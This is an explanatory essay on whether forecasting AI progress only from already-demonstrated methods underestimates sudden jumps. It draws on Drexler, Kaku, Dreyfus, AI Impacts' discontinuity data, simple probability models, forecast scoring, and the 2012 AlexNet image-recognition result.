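# Does Forecasting AI Only from Proven Mechanisms Miss Sudden Gains?

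## What it means to forecast only from proven mechanisms

Forecasters have polled experts, extended graphs of past progress, and reasoned from existing methods to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and by when. Those who reason from existing methods often count only methods that somebody has already shown to work. They ask how far ordinary improvement will carry those methods and give no credit to inventions nobody has made yet. The practice has no settled name, but *proven-mechanisms rule* describes it well enough. A *mechanism* is any describable method by which a machine comes to do something, such as training a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers) on photographs that people have labelled.

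Forecasting only from proven mechanisms sounds prudent, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has forecast driverless cars in much the same spirit. Sometimes a new method gives researchers, all at once, gains that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. Forecasters call such a jump a *discontinuity*, and critics of the rule, including the researcher Ege Erdil, object that it leaves these jumps out.

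### The rule as a procedure

In practice the rule comes to three steps.

1. List the mechanisms that somebody had demonstrated by the date of the forecast.
2. Estimate how much each one will improve at a foreseeable rate, through faster computers, more data and ordinary engineering.
3. Forecast what the improved mechanisms would deliver, and leave out everything else.

A forecaster can firmly believe that somebody will find a better method and still leave it out at step 3, because nobody can yet describe the method or predict when it will be found.

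Most of the trouble starts with the word "demonstrated" in step 1. Suppose a team has trained a neural network to read handwritten digits on envelopes, and a forecaster wants to know whether computers will be able to name the objects in ordinary photographs ten years later. On the *strict version* of the rule, a mechanism goes on the list only if somebody has shown it doing that task. Nobody has shown the network naming objects in photographs, so the strict forecaster leaves it out and projects from whatever does work on photographs at the time, perhaps a set of hand-written rules about edges and colours. On the *loose version*, a mechanism qualifies if it has worked on anything, at any scale. The loose forecaster keeps the network and asks what it would do with a thousand times the data. Both forecasters are applying the rule to the same facts, and they may well reach opposite answers.

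The drawback of the loose version is that its list includes many ideas that will fail, because nearly every idea in the history of AI has worked on something small. The forecaster has no easy way to tell the future failures from the successes.

A forecast also needs to specify what it predicts. The envelope network's *capability* is what it can do under stated conditions, such as reading clean digits in a laboratory. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare systems over time, such as ten thousand digit images that the network never met in training. *Deployment* is reliable use at scale, such as a postal service relying on the network to read real mail, including smudged envelopes. A high benchmark score is decent evidence of capability and rather weak evidence of deployment. A forecast that "computers will read handwriting by 1995" could be right about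 one of these and badly wrong about another.

A forecast made only from proven mechanisms can be read as a floor or as a central forecast. A *floor forecast* claims that at least this much will be possible. It can be false only if the listed mechanisms fail to improve, so a surprise invention doesn't make it wrong. A *central forecast* claims that this is the most likely outcome, and a surprise invention can make it wrong. Leaving out unknown mechanisms is legitimate for a floor almost by definition, but a central forecast also needs an argument that they will probably add little before the date in question. People mistake a floor forecast for a central one without noticing, usually by dropping the words "at least".

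### Physical law or a working prototype

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his books on building things molecule by molecule, developed a method that is unusually careful about setting lower bounds on what future technology could do. He calls it exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* defines it as design that aims to understand what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas ordinary design aims to make a product. The engineer starts from well-understood physics and materials, sketches a device that stays within those limits, and checks that it would work if somebody could build it, even if nobody yet knows how.

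Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket theorist. By 1903, according to a review of Drexler's *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He had no idea how to make the engines, fuel tanks or guidance system, and could show only that no physical law ruled them out and that known materials would suffice. According to a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, the method yields "a subset of the potential capabilities" of future technology. Other, unforeseen devices may exist, so the subset is a lower bound on those capabilities.

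It also gives a floor but no date. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* reports that the time needed to reach the technologies Drexler describes "is unknown". In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that Drexler's physics is compatible with steady growth that reaches its limits in a few centuries, and equally with growth ten times slower that goes on for millennia. Hanson accuses Drexler of forgetting this when he discusses society, where he writes as though the technology will arrive suddenly and perhaps soon.

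Drexler has sometimes predicted dates, and these have held up less well than his physics. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls an evaluation of thirty-year forecasts made in 1995, in which Drexler came last of seven futurists. He had expected complete molecular assemblers and uploaded minds by 2026. By 2015 he was more guarded. *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy's research into the field, reports that he did not expect factories of this kind within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort could possibly build them in that time.

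Exploratory engineering is looser than even the loose version of the rule, since a mechanism need never have worked on anything. Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York, set a much higher bar in his book *Physics of the Future* (2011), which runs to the year 2100. According to Air University's review, also titled *Physics of the Future*, he checked that every development was consistent with the known laws of physics, with no major revision of those laws, and that a prototype of each technology already existed. The physics check ruled out teleportation and wormholes for the rest of the century, as the review *Futurology* (2011) notes. The prototype check is stricter. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this sci fi*, Kaku said he differed from science fiction because "everything in my book has a prototype".

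Drexler and Kaku applied different standards of proof to the same technology and reached different conclusions. Drexler thinks known physics is enough to establish that molecular manufacturing is feasible. Kaku called nanotechnology "purely speculative at this point" in an earlier book, according to a reader's account in Foresight Institute's *Physicist Michio Kaku dismissive of nanotech*.

One weakness of the prototype check is that the list of prototypes is only as good as the forecaster's contacts. Kaku interviewed more than 300 scientists, and Gershenfeld (2011), in his review *Physics of the Future*, called the outcome "a kind of future by committee". Kaku promised real-time spoken translators, but Gershenfeld pointed out that an app for this already existed. Kaku also covered one kind of electronic paper but missed the kind that e-book readers were already using.

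A prototype also doesn't show when a product will be ready. Kaku told the *Monitor* that by 2020 people would go online through their contact lenses, and he had tried a military eyepiece that did something similar. Gershenfeld objected that the eye cannot easily focus on a light source so close to it, and that Kaku had not discussed the problem. In 2020 nobody could buy such lenses. Here the rule produced a forecast that was too early, though people usually criticize it for producing forecasts that are too late.

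Kaku's remarks on robots in the same interview show the more familiar failure. He said that robots lack common sense, and that programmers could write down the rules of common sense one by one, but there are hundreds of millions of them. This is a reasonable projection for hand-written rules, but a poor basis for saying what robots cannot do, because it treats hand-written rules as the only mechanism.

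### An early argument from the limits of existing methods

That step, from the limits of a method to the limits of machines, has a long history in AI. Its best-known early example is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which the philosopher Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyfus surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of them he found dramatic early success on easy tasks, followed by a stall. The best-remembered case is chess, where Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1960, the program Simon built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

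Besides mocking the record, Dreyfus offered an explanation of why the methods stalled. Chess programs of the day examined possible moves and replies, whose number grows exponentially with each move ahead, and used rules of thumb to discard unpromising branches. A human player first notices that a rook is undefended, without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts counting out moves. The difficulty gets worse outside formal games. Somebody betting on horses looks at age, jockey and past performance, but a horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner might decide the race. A program can't finish checking every possibly relevant fact, but if it works from a fixed list, it will sometimes miss the fact that matters. Because digital computers must have everything spelled out, Dreyfus concluded that they could do well only where that is feasible. For other tasks,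 he thought researchers would need a different kind of machine, and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) call Dreyfus's forecast astoundingly prescient for 1965. They say he was often right for the right reasons, for instance in predicting that computers would struggle with ambiguity, but fault him for pushing his claims to extremes and for failing to foresee that researchers would develop new methods.

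His mistakes fall in different places, though, and the chess one was not about a missing mechanism. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it did so largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is the very approach Dreyfus had watched fail. He had the right item on the list and underestimated what faster hardware would do for it. (In fairness, he wrote that only experiment could settle how far faster machines would push the frontier. He then guessed that "the boundary may be near".)

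On pattern recognition, Dreyfus quoted two researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who complained that no program could generate the features it used to recognise things, so people had to supply them. He then mentioned an exception, a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and evaluated its own features with some success, but he dismissed it as another kind of rigid enumeration. He could exclude it under the strict version of the rule because it came nowhere near human pattern recognition. A forecaster using the loose version in 1965 would have had to count it, and machines that learn their own features later proved very important.

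Simon had also been forecasting from existing mechanisms. In 1958 he and his colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from programs already in existence to reach their goals. Simon and Dreyfus began from much the same programs, but Simon assumed they would keep improving and Dreyfus assumed they would not. The rule by itself does not settle which of them to believe. It allows Dreyfus to forecast that these methods will stall, but it does not support his final conclusion that no digital computer will succeed. That conclusion covers every mechanism, including those nobody has found, and so treats the least progress we should expect as the most that is possible.

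Some people in the field did not take Dreyfus seriously even on the narrower point. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

### Why careful people hold the rule

In AI, people who forecast only from proven mechanisms are usually reacting to an oversold demonstration. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first step fallacy" for the error of treating limited early success as a valid basis for predicting that a project will finally succeed. Dreyfus, who took up the term again decades later in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compared this to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. People can recognize many exaggerated press releases by asking what the mechanism is and whether it has done the particular task.

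The holders can also say that their forecasts are open to inspection. A reader who doubts Kaku can ask to see the prototype, and one who doubts Tsiolkovsky can redo the sums. Dreyfus asked people to judge AI by "the promises and the results". Intuitions about coming breakthroughs offer nothing comparable to check. There is an engineering reason to give demonstrations this much weight, too. In a passage of *Radical Abundance* on the reading site Farnam Street, Drexler observes that one successful design can validate a concept however many earlier versions failed. A working example settles the question of possibility for good. (The same observation cuts against Dreyfus, since a run of failed chess programs could not show that the next one would fail.)

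Forecasters who rely only on proven mechanisms also want to avoid betting on luck. Nobody can predict when an invention will come, so a planner who counts on one has to make up both its date and the size of its effect. An engineer deciding what to build next year, or an official budgeting for it, often needs to know only what existing methods will deliver. The argument is much weaker for somebody preparing for what might go wrong, who needs to know how far progress could exceed that.

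### Extending a trend is a different method

Forecasting only from proven mechanisms differs from *trend extrapolation*, which continues a measured rate of progress without asking which mechanisms will sustain it, though both look conservative. Armstrong and colleagues separate causal models, which are based on how a thing works, from non-causal ones, which carry a pattern forward. Their example of a successful non-causal model is Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips, which has continued through several changes in the underlying technology. A forecaster using only proven mechanisms would have projected the chips of the day up to their physical limits and stopped there. Somebody who extended the trend was betting, perhaps without realising it, that engineers would keep finding replacements at about the old rate. The proven-mechanisms rule deliberately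 excludes such undiscovered mechanisms.

In practice forecasters combine proven mechanisms with trends, because step 2 requires a rate of improvement, which normally comes from a trend. Kaku relied on Moore's law for about ten years ahead and then expected it to falter and collapse. Hanson based his estimate for nanotechnology entirely on a trend. He guessed that the field had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and so estimated that the rest would take one to three centuries, without naming a method for getting there.

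Testing whether the rule misses sudden gains requires going back to a particular date and establishing what someone had demonstrated by then, on which task, and what the strict and loose versions of the rule would have implied. It also requires finding out what forecasters wrote at the time and what happened afterwards, whether on a benchmark, as a capability or in deployment. The forecasts have to come from dated documents of the time, because once the winning mechanism is known, almost anyone can draw up a list that would have included it.

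## Which way the errors should run, and how to measure them

We can use elementary probability to work out which way a forecast from proven mechanisms should err before reading the old documents. Leaving out inventions makes the forecast too late, while mistaking a demonstration for a finished product makes it too early.

### Two routes to one capability

Suppose a capability, say naming the objects in photographs, can arrive by a route somebody already knows or by one nobody has found yet. Write K(t) for the chance that the known route delivers it within t years, and U(t) for the chance that an undiscovered route does. After t years the capability is still missing only if both routes have failed. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of a double failure is (1 − K(t)) × (1 − U(t)), and the chance that the capability has arrived is

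P(t) = 1 − (1 − K(t)) × (1 − U(t)).

A forecaster who counts only proven mechanisms reports K(t) and leaves out U(t) × (1 − K(t)). That term is always zero or positive, so omitting it can make a forecast too late but never too early.

Suppose a known route to a capability has a 20 per cent chance of working within ten years, and an undiscovered route has a *hazard rate* (the chance per unit of time that something will happen, given that it hasn't yet) of 5 per cent a year. The chance that the undiscovered route doesn't turn up in ten years is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. Both routes fail with probability 0.80 × 0.61, or about 49 per cent, so the capability has about a 51 per cent chance of arriving, compared with 20 per cent if the forecaster counts only the known route.

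The gap looks worse when the forecasts are expressed as dates. If the known route's chance also builds up at a steady hazard, a forecast that counts only that route reaches a 50% chance after about 31 years, while one that counts both routes reaches it in a little under ten.

The 5 per cent is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. A hazard of 1 per cent a year gives 28 per cent over the decade, and a hazard of 10 per cent gives 71 per cent. The answer also depends on K, the chance that the known route succeeds. When K is 90 per cent, adding the undiscovered route raises the total only to 94 per cent. The rule therefore does the most harm for tasks that look remote, and little harm for tasks that existing methods have nearly mastered.

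Treating the two routes as independent is also a simplification, because faster chips or a bigger budget may help both. If the undiscovered route works whenever the known one does, the total falls to 39 per cent. If the two never work together, it rises to 59 per cent. Both totals are well above 20 per cent, but they are consistent with a forecast that gave 20 per cent as a floor.

### One path or many

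In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes how people come to set U too low. Pessimists picture a technology as a chain in which every link is necessary, find a weak link, and conclude that the technology will fail. But engineers can replace the weak part, work around it, or switch to another design, so for a technology, Gwern writes, "to fail it must fail in all ways".

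Suppose a device needs five parts, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of working. The chance that all five work is 8 per cent. If engineers have one independent substitute for each part, with the same chance of working, the chance of filling each role rises to 84 per cent and the device's chance rises to 42 per cent. With two substitutes for each part, the device's chance is 72 per cent. A critic who considered only the original design could estimate each part's chance correctly and still be far too pessimistic about the device.

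One of Gwern's examples is Moore's law, which outlasted the vacuum tube. A critic could have shown from good physics that tubes would soon stop shrinking, but engineers moved to transistors. Any one technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens out, and a long run of exponential growth may be a series of such curves. Similarly, a critic of the Wright brothers could have correctly said that their machine would never fly like a bird, then wrongly concluded that people would never fly.

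Gwern allows that the single-chain picture is correct when a physical law rules out the goal itself or when every possible design has to pass through the same bottleneck. As an example of a bottleneck, one proposed way to produce a heavily optimised human genome is to select embryos over many laboratory generations, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that, so the whole plan depends on it. Another way is to build the genome from scratch, and chemists have many competing methods for joining its components. Gwern bets on building from scratch, although embryo selection has a considerable head start.

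The argument is useful for exposing bad reasons for pessimism but much less useful for estimating a probability. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, two of Gwern's main cases, both succeeded, and both had the money to pursue several methods at once. A poorly funded field may try one path at a time. Substitutes also tend to share weaknesses, so the 42 and 72 per cent above are too high. And even if one path out of many will probably work, we still don't know when.

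Still, psychologists have evidence that people get this kind of problem wrong. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. One bet paid if at least one of seven draws came up red from a bag that was 10 per cent red. That happens 52 per cent of the time, but most people preferred a simple bet with a 50 per cent chance. Most also turned down the simple bet for one that paid only if all seven draws came up red from a bag that was 90 per cent red, which happens 48 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and do not adjust far enough. They therefore underrate events that need only one success in many tries, as an invention does.

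People also give too little weight to whatever is missing from a list. The experiment in *Fault Trees* used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as "battery charge insufficient" and a catch-all for "all other problems". People were "quite insensitive" to what the diagram had left out. A list of proven mechanisms is like one of these diagrams, and undiscovered mechanisms belong in the catch-all branch, if the forecaster includes one.

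### From a demonstration to reliable use

Tversky and Kahneman compare the 48 per cent bet, which people liked too much, to developing a new product. The product succeeds only if each of a series of steps does, and people who overestimate the chance that every step will succeed become too optimistic about whether a project will finish on time.

The *reliability offset*, L, is the delay in years between a capability's demonstration and its deployment. If P(t) is the chance that the capability has been demonstrated by year t, the chance of reliable use by then is P(t − L). Treating the demonstration as sufficient sets L to zero, which makes the forecast too early.

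In the example above, the chance of a demonstration within ten years was 51 per cent. With an offset of five years, the chance of reliable use within ten years is 30 per cent, because the demonstration has to come in the first five. With an offset of about seven years, it is 20 per cent, the figure that the forecaster who ignored both inventions and reliability would have given. Two serious mistakes can cancel out, so a forecast that turns out well is weak evidence that its method was sound.

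The length of L depends mainly on how much failure users can tolerate. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that some tasks have "a very large demo-to-product gap". He thinks the gap is widest where failure does the most harm. He includes serious software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people, but not casual programming, where it doesn't much matter if something breaks.

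*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate roughly how much later a system becomes reliable enough for one use than for another. Experienced workers graded the answers that 41 language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) gave on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. The share of answers that a manager would not accept without edits halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On that trend, a system that fails 30 per cent of the time would reach 15 per cent, which may be fine for first drafts, in two to three years. Reaching 1 per cent, which another use might require, would take about five halvings, or 11 to 14 years, and each further tenfold cut would take another seven to nine. The rate comes from models released over little more than a year, so the exact figures are uncertain, and faster progress would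 shorten the gap between uses in proportion.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures how sudden a gain is by how many years of ordinary progress it equals. If the best score on a benchmark has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system adds 30 points at once, the gain equals 15 years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* then subtracts the years that actually passed since the last record. In its worked example, a measure stood at 600 units and had been growing by 2 a year, and five years later a new development took it to 800. The 200-unit gain is worth 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Likewise, the 30 points count as 15 years only if the new system arrives right after the previous record, and as 12 if three years have passed. A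 field that stands still for a century and then catches up to its old trend all at once shows no discontinuity. For measures that grow by a steady percentage, the method uses growth rates. If a quantity has doubled every two years, an eightfold jump is three doublings, or six years of progress.

These measurements depend on the earlier rate, which the researchers had to judge by eye. They normally assumed a straight line or an exponential curve, and chose how far back each trend should start. They labelled jumps of more than ten years "substantial" and jumps of a hundred or more "large". Almost any new point looks surprising against a noisy or patchy record, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke from a well-established trend, and called those that did "robust".

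Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 technological trends (38 in her summary). Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but their records were too unclear to support much of a conclusion. The ten events with robust jumps of more than a century were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

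AI Impacts found these trends by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some by offering a bounty, and investigating those with usable data. The researchers describe the set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, so its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Thirty-two per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred about once per trend per thousand years, which is roughly a 1 per cent chance in any decade, though that average includes some very long, slow histories. They accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend. Grace came away thinking discontinuities were more common than she had previously believed.

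Only some of the ten jumps would have surprised a forecaster who relied on proven mechanisms. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already match the average speed of a record ocean liner of 1909, but it didn't have the range to cross the Atlantic. Planes flew faster and further every year, and when they could finally cover the roughly 1,600 miles in 1919, years of gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record at once. Under the strict version of the rule, a forecaster in 1910 would have left planes out because nobody had flown one across an ocean, but under the loose version the forecaster would have included them and might have predicted the jump. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the missile jump in the same way.

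Nuclear weapons, by contrast, relied on fission, which physicists had only recently discovered, so no list drawn up in 1935 could have included it. The ceramic is the most awkward case. Physicists thought the accepted theory, from 1957, ruled out conduction without resistance at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 researchers found a material that managed it at more than 90. A forecaster who set U at zero because of this physical limit would have had one of Gwern's two good reasons for pessimism, and would still have been wrong because the theory did not cover every material.

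Neither of the two AI trends in the collection showed a substantial jump. The rating of the best chess program was never ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-labelling contest in 2012, was not ten years ahead either, though it had only two earlier years of results to compare against. But ten years is a coarse threshold for this purpose, because Grace's count would omit a six-year jump that would make a five-year forecast badly wrong.

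### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

The same invention can be a huge leap on one measure and nothing much on another. AI Impacts has several cases of this.

| Event | A measure that jumps | A measure that hardly moves |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size, assuming steady exponential growth: about 400 years | Ship size, assuming the accelerating curve that warships had followed: 11 to 13 years |
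| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message: about 2,000 years | Speed of a message of more than 1,400 words: slower than by ship |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic: about 350 years | Flight airspeed records: no jump of ten years until 1956 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive: about 7,000 years | Energy per unit of cost: no clear gain |

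For the *Great Eastern*, even the quantity measured is the same, and only the assumed curve differs. The telegraph and the aeroplane show how a threshold can create a jump, because improvements don't count until the technology can cross the ocean, when they all count at once.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) found more sudden jumps in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton one person can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six trends in overall product performance had two in total, neither of them large. A likely reason is that people who care about a result work on it constantly and use up the easy gains as they appear, whereas a single engineer can decide to build a much larger ship.

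A commenter on the LessWrong article *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people pick such measures in hindsight, and writes of a trend line through explosive yields, "You wouldn't even have thought of drawing that particular line." That seems too strong for explosives, since anyone loading a bomber cares about power per weight. But the objection is fair for many other measures, so a forecaster should name the measure before the result is known.

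A measure can also hide the size of a jump if it has a maximum, as percentage scores do. If the best system gets 80 per cent right and progress has been 2 points a year, the largest jump the score can show is ten years' progress, however good the new system is.

Current AI has all these problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task, timed by how long people need for it, a model can complete half the time. Most of its tasks are in software, and on them the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. When the curve is that steep, a modest improvement takes tasks of a certain length from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues found a much flatter curve across their thousands of ordinary work tasks, where making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. A better model then does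 slightly better on everything, and nobody sees a jump. The height of the bar matters as well. Over all the models, workers judged 60 per cent of answers at least minimally sufficient, 49.7 per cent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent better than that. (Researchers who dispute whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow are partly arguing about all-or-nothing scoring of this kind.)

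Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI progress. Progress had sped up on three of them, and the best fit combined a one-off jump with a faster trend after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories have concentrated their training. Estimates of the speed-up's size also vary by measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates it at 90 per cent from April 2024 on Epoch AI's own index, and 40 per cent from October 2024 on METR's measure.

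The choice of curve can reverse the conclusion about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data, which METR had read as exponential growth, and concluded that progress had already passed its fastest point. Two months later, Epoch AI's analysis found that the same measure was accelerating. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Early in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above METR's trend line, but Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for it ran from 5 hours to 66, and a result at the lower end would have been far less impressive.

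### Scoring a forecast

People usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who answers 50 per cent to everything.

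In the two-route example the real chance was 51 per cent. A forecaster who keeps saying 20 per cent about events like that will average a Brier score of about 0.35, which is worse than saying 50 per cent every time. On any single question, though, there is a 49 per cent chance that the event doesn't happen, and then the 20 per cent forecaster gets the better score. It would take about forty independent questions of this kind to show clearly that the gap between a forecaster who said 20 and one who said 51 wasn't luck, and there have been far fewer famous surprises in AI than that.

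Squaring also removes the direction of the error, which we need to decide whether the rule makes forecasts too late. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, shows that direction. Tversky and Kahneman describe measuring it by tallying the events given the same probability and counting how many occurred. Forecasts ran late if half the events rated at 20 per cent happened, and early if only 20 per cent of those rated at 50 per cent did. Few people keep such a tally because, as Tversky and Kahneman observe, people don't naturally group events by how likely they once seemed. Researchers who do so mostly find overconfidence. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman cite, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but about 30 per cent of the true values fell outside.

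Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which predicted breakthroughs will arrive on time. If 30 per cent of them do, someone who gives each a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalises that person for not separating the breakthroughs that arrive on time from those that don't, so the two measures are best used together.

Neither suits a floor forecast. "At least 20 per cent" is still true when the event happens, so a scorer who treats it as a plain 20 will mark it down unfairly. But a forecaster can also make sure a floor is never proved wrong by setting it uselessly low. The scorer has to work out from the original text whether the forecaster meant a floor or a point estimate, and the text is often vague.

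Scoring long-range forecasts before their predicted dates can reveal which were too late but not which were too early, whatever the forecasters' real bias. If somebody predicted in 2015 that a capability would arrive in 2040 and it arrives in 2026, the forecast was clearly too late. If the forecast was too early, nobody will know until 2040.

### Which forecasts people remember

The record of forecasts is also selective, because surprises make better stories. When a machine does something two years after a sceptic said it could not, people quote the sceptic for decades, but nobody has written an article about a sceptic who correctly said in 2010 that no household robot would be cooking dinner by 2015.

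Selective recall can distort a method's apparent record. As an invented example, suppose a hundred people forecast from proven mechanisms and ninety are right. If later writers recall half of the misses and one in thirty of the successes, the literature will contain five misses and three successes. A reader will conclude that the method usually fails, even though it worked nine times in ten.

People find this hard to correct for even when they know about it. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated some and underestimated others, probably partly because of how much they had heard about each cause and how memorable it was. Telling them to avoid these influences did not help, and advice to remember the quiet successes will probably do little either. It works better to fix the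 questions in advance, put them to everyone and score every answer, which some surveys of AI researchers have made possible.

Hindsight also biases the scorer. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, on the failures of intelligence analysts, warns that critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done in the analysts' place. Someone grading Dreyfus today will find it hard not to see Uhr and Vossler's feature-learning program as an obvious clue.

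## Deep learning for images and the game of Go

Image recognition is a good first test of the proven-mechanisms rule because the method that won had been public for more than twenty years. A forecaster listing mechanisms in 2011 could have included it, but most computer vision specialists had dismissed it.

### What researchers had shown before 2012

The method was the neural network, which consists of layers of many simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable *weight*, adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the total. The first layer takes in the colours of the pixels, and the last produces a score for each possible label.

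A neural network may have millions of weights. *Backpropagation*, a procedure that several researchers worked out in the 1970s and 1980s, finds good values for them from labelled examples.

1. Run a picture through the network and compare the scores with the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers, calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. Shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeat with more pictures.

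Nobody has to specify which features matter, so backpropagation supplied what Selfridge and Neisser had complained was missing in Dreyfus's day.

*Convolution* greatly reduces the number of weights. Each convolutional unit takes in only a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same detector at every position, because an edge looks the same in every corner. The network that won in 2012 takes 150,528 numbers as input and has 290,400 units in its first layer. If every unit had its own link to every input, that layer would need about 44 billion weights. With 96 shared detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, it needs about 35,000.

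By 1990 the French researcher Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained such a network to read handwritten digits. Networks with many layers should have been the most impressive, but they proved very hard to train. In a prologue added to the 2017 reissue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton recall that many researchers decided that training them was too difficult. Most vision researchers thought that people had to design vision systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

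That account comes from the winners, who tend to remember their opponents as more foolish than they were. Neural networks had disappointed people for twenty years, so a sceptic in 2005 had good evidence.

### Data, chips and size

The sceptics had mostly seen networks that were too small and trained on too few examples. "We just did not have the computers that we needed," LeCun says of the 1980s in *Helping robots see the big picture*. Nobody had millions of labelled pictures either, and even in the 2000s researchers typically worked with tens of thousands. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet by paying people online to label photographs. It has more than 15 million pictures in about 22,000 categories, and its annual contest used 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories.

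The extra computing power came from graphics processors, chips that carry out many similar calculations at once. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network in five to six days on two graphics processors sold for video games. The network had 60 million weights, and its size helped it work. Removing any one of the middle layers raised its error rate when allowed a single guess by about two percentage points.

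The team also used newer tricks. With a simplified unit that passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, a small test network learned six times faster than with the traditional kind. If that ratio held for the full network, the older units would have stretched a week's training to about a month. To keep the network from memorising its examples, the team trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step. So the win did not come from scale alone. A forecaster would have had to count these tricks as ordinary engineering, which seems fair for most of them, though less obviously for dropout.

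### The 2012 result and the trend before it

Each contest entry gets five guesses per photograph, and its error rate is the share of photographs for which none of the five is right. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 per cent, and researchers later reduced the error on the same photographs to 25.7 per cent. In 2012 the network, now usually called AlexNet, won with 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team got that result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Using only the contest's photographs, the team's best error rate was 16.4 per cent.

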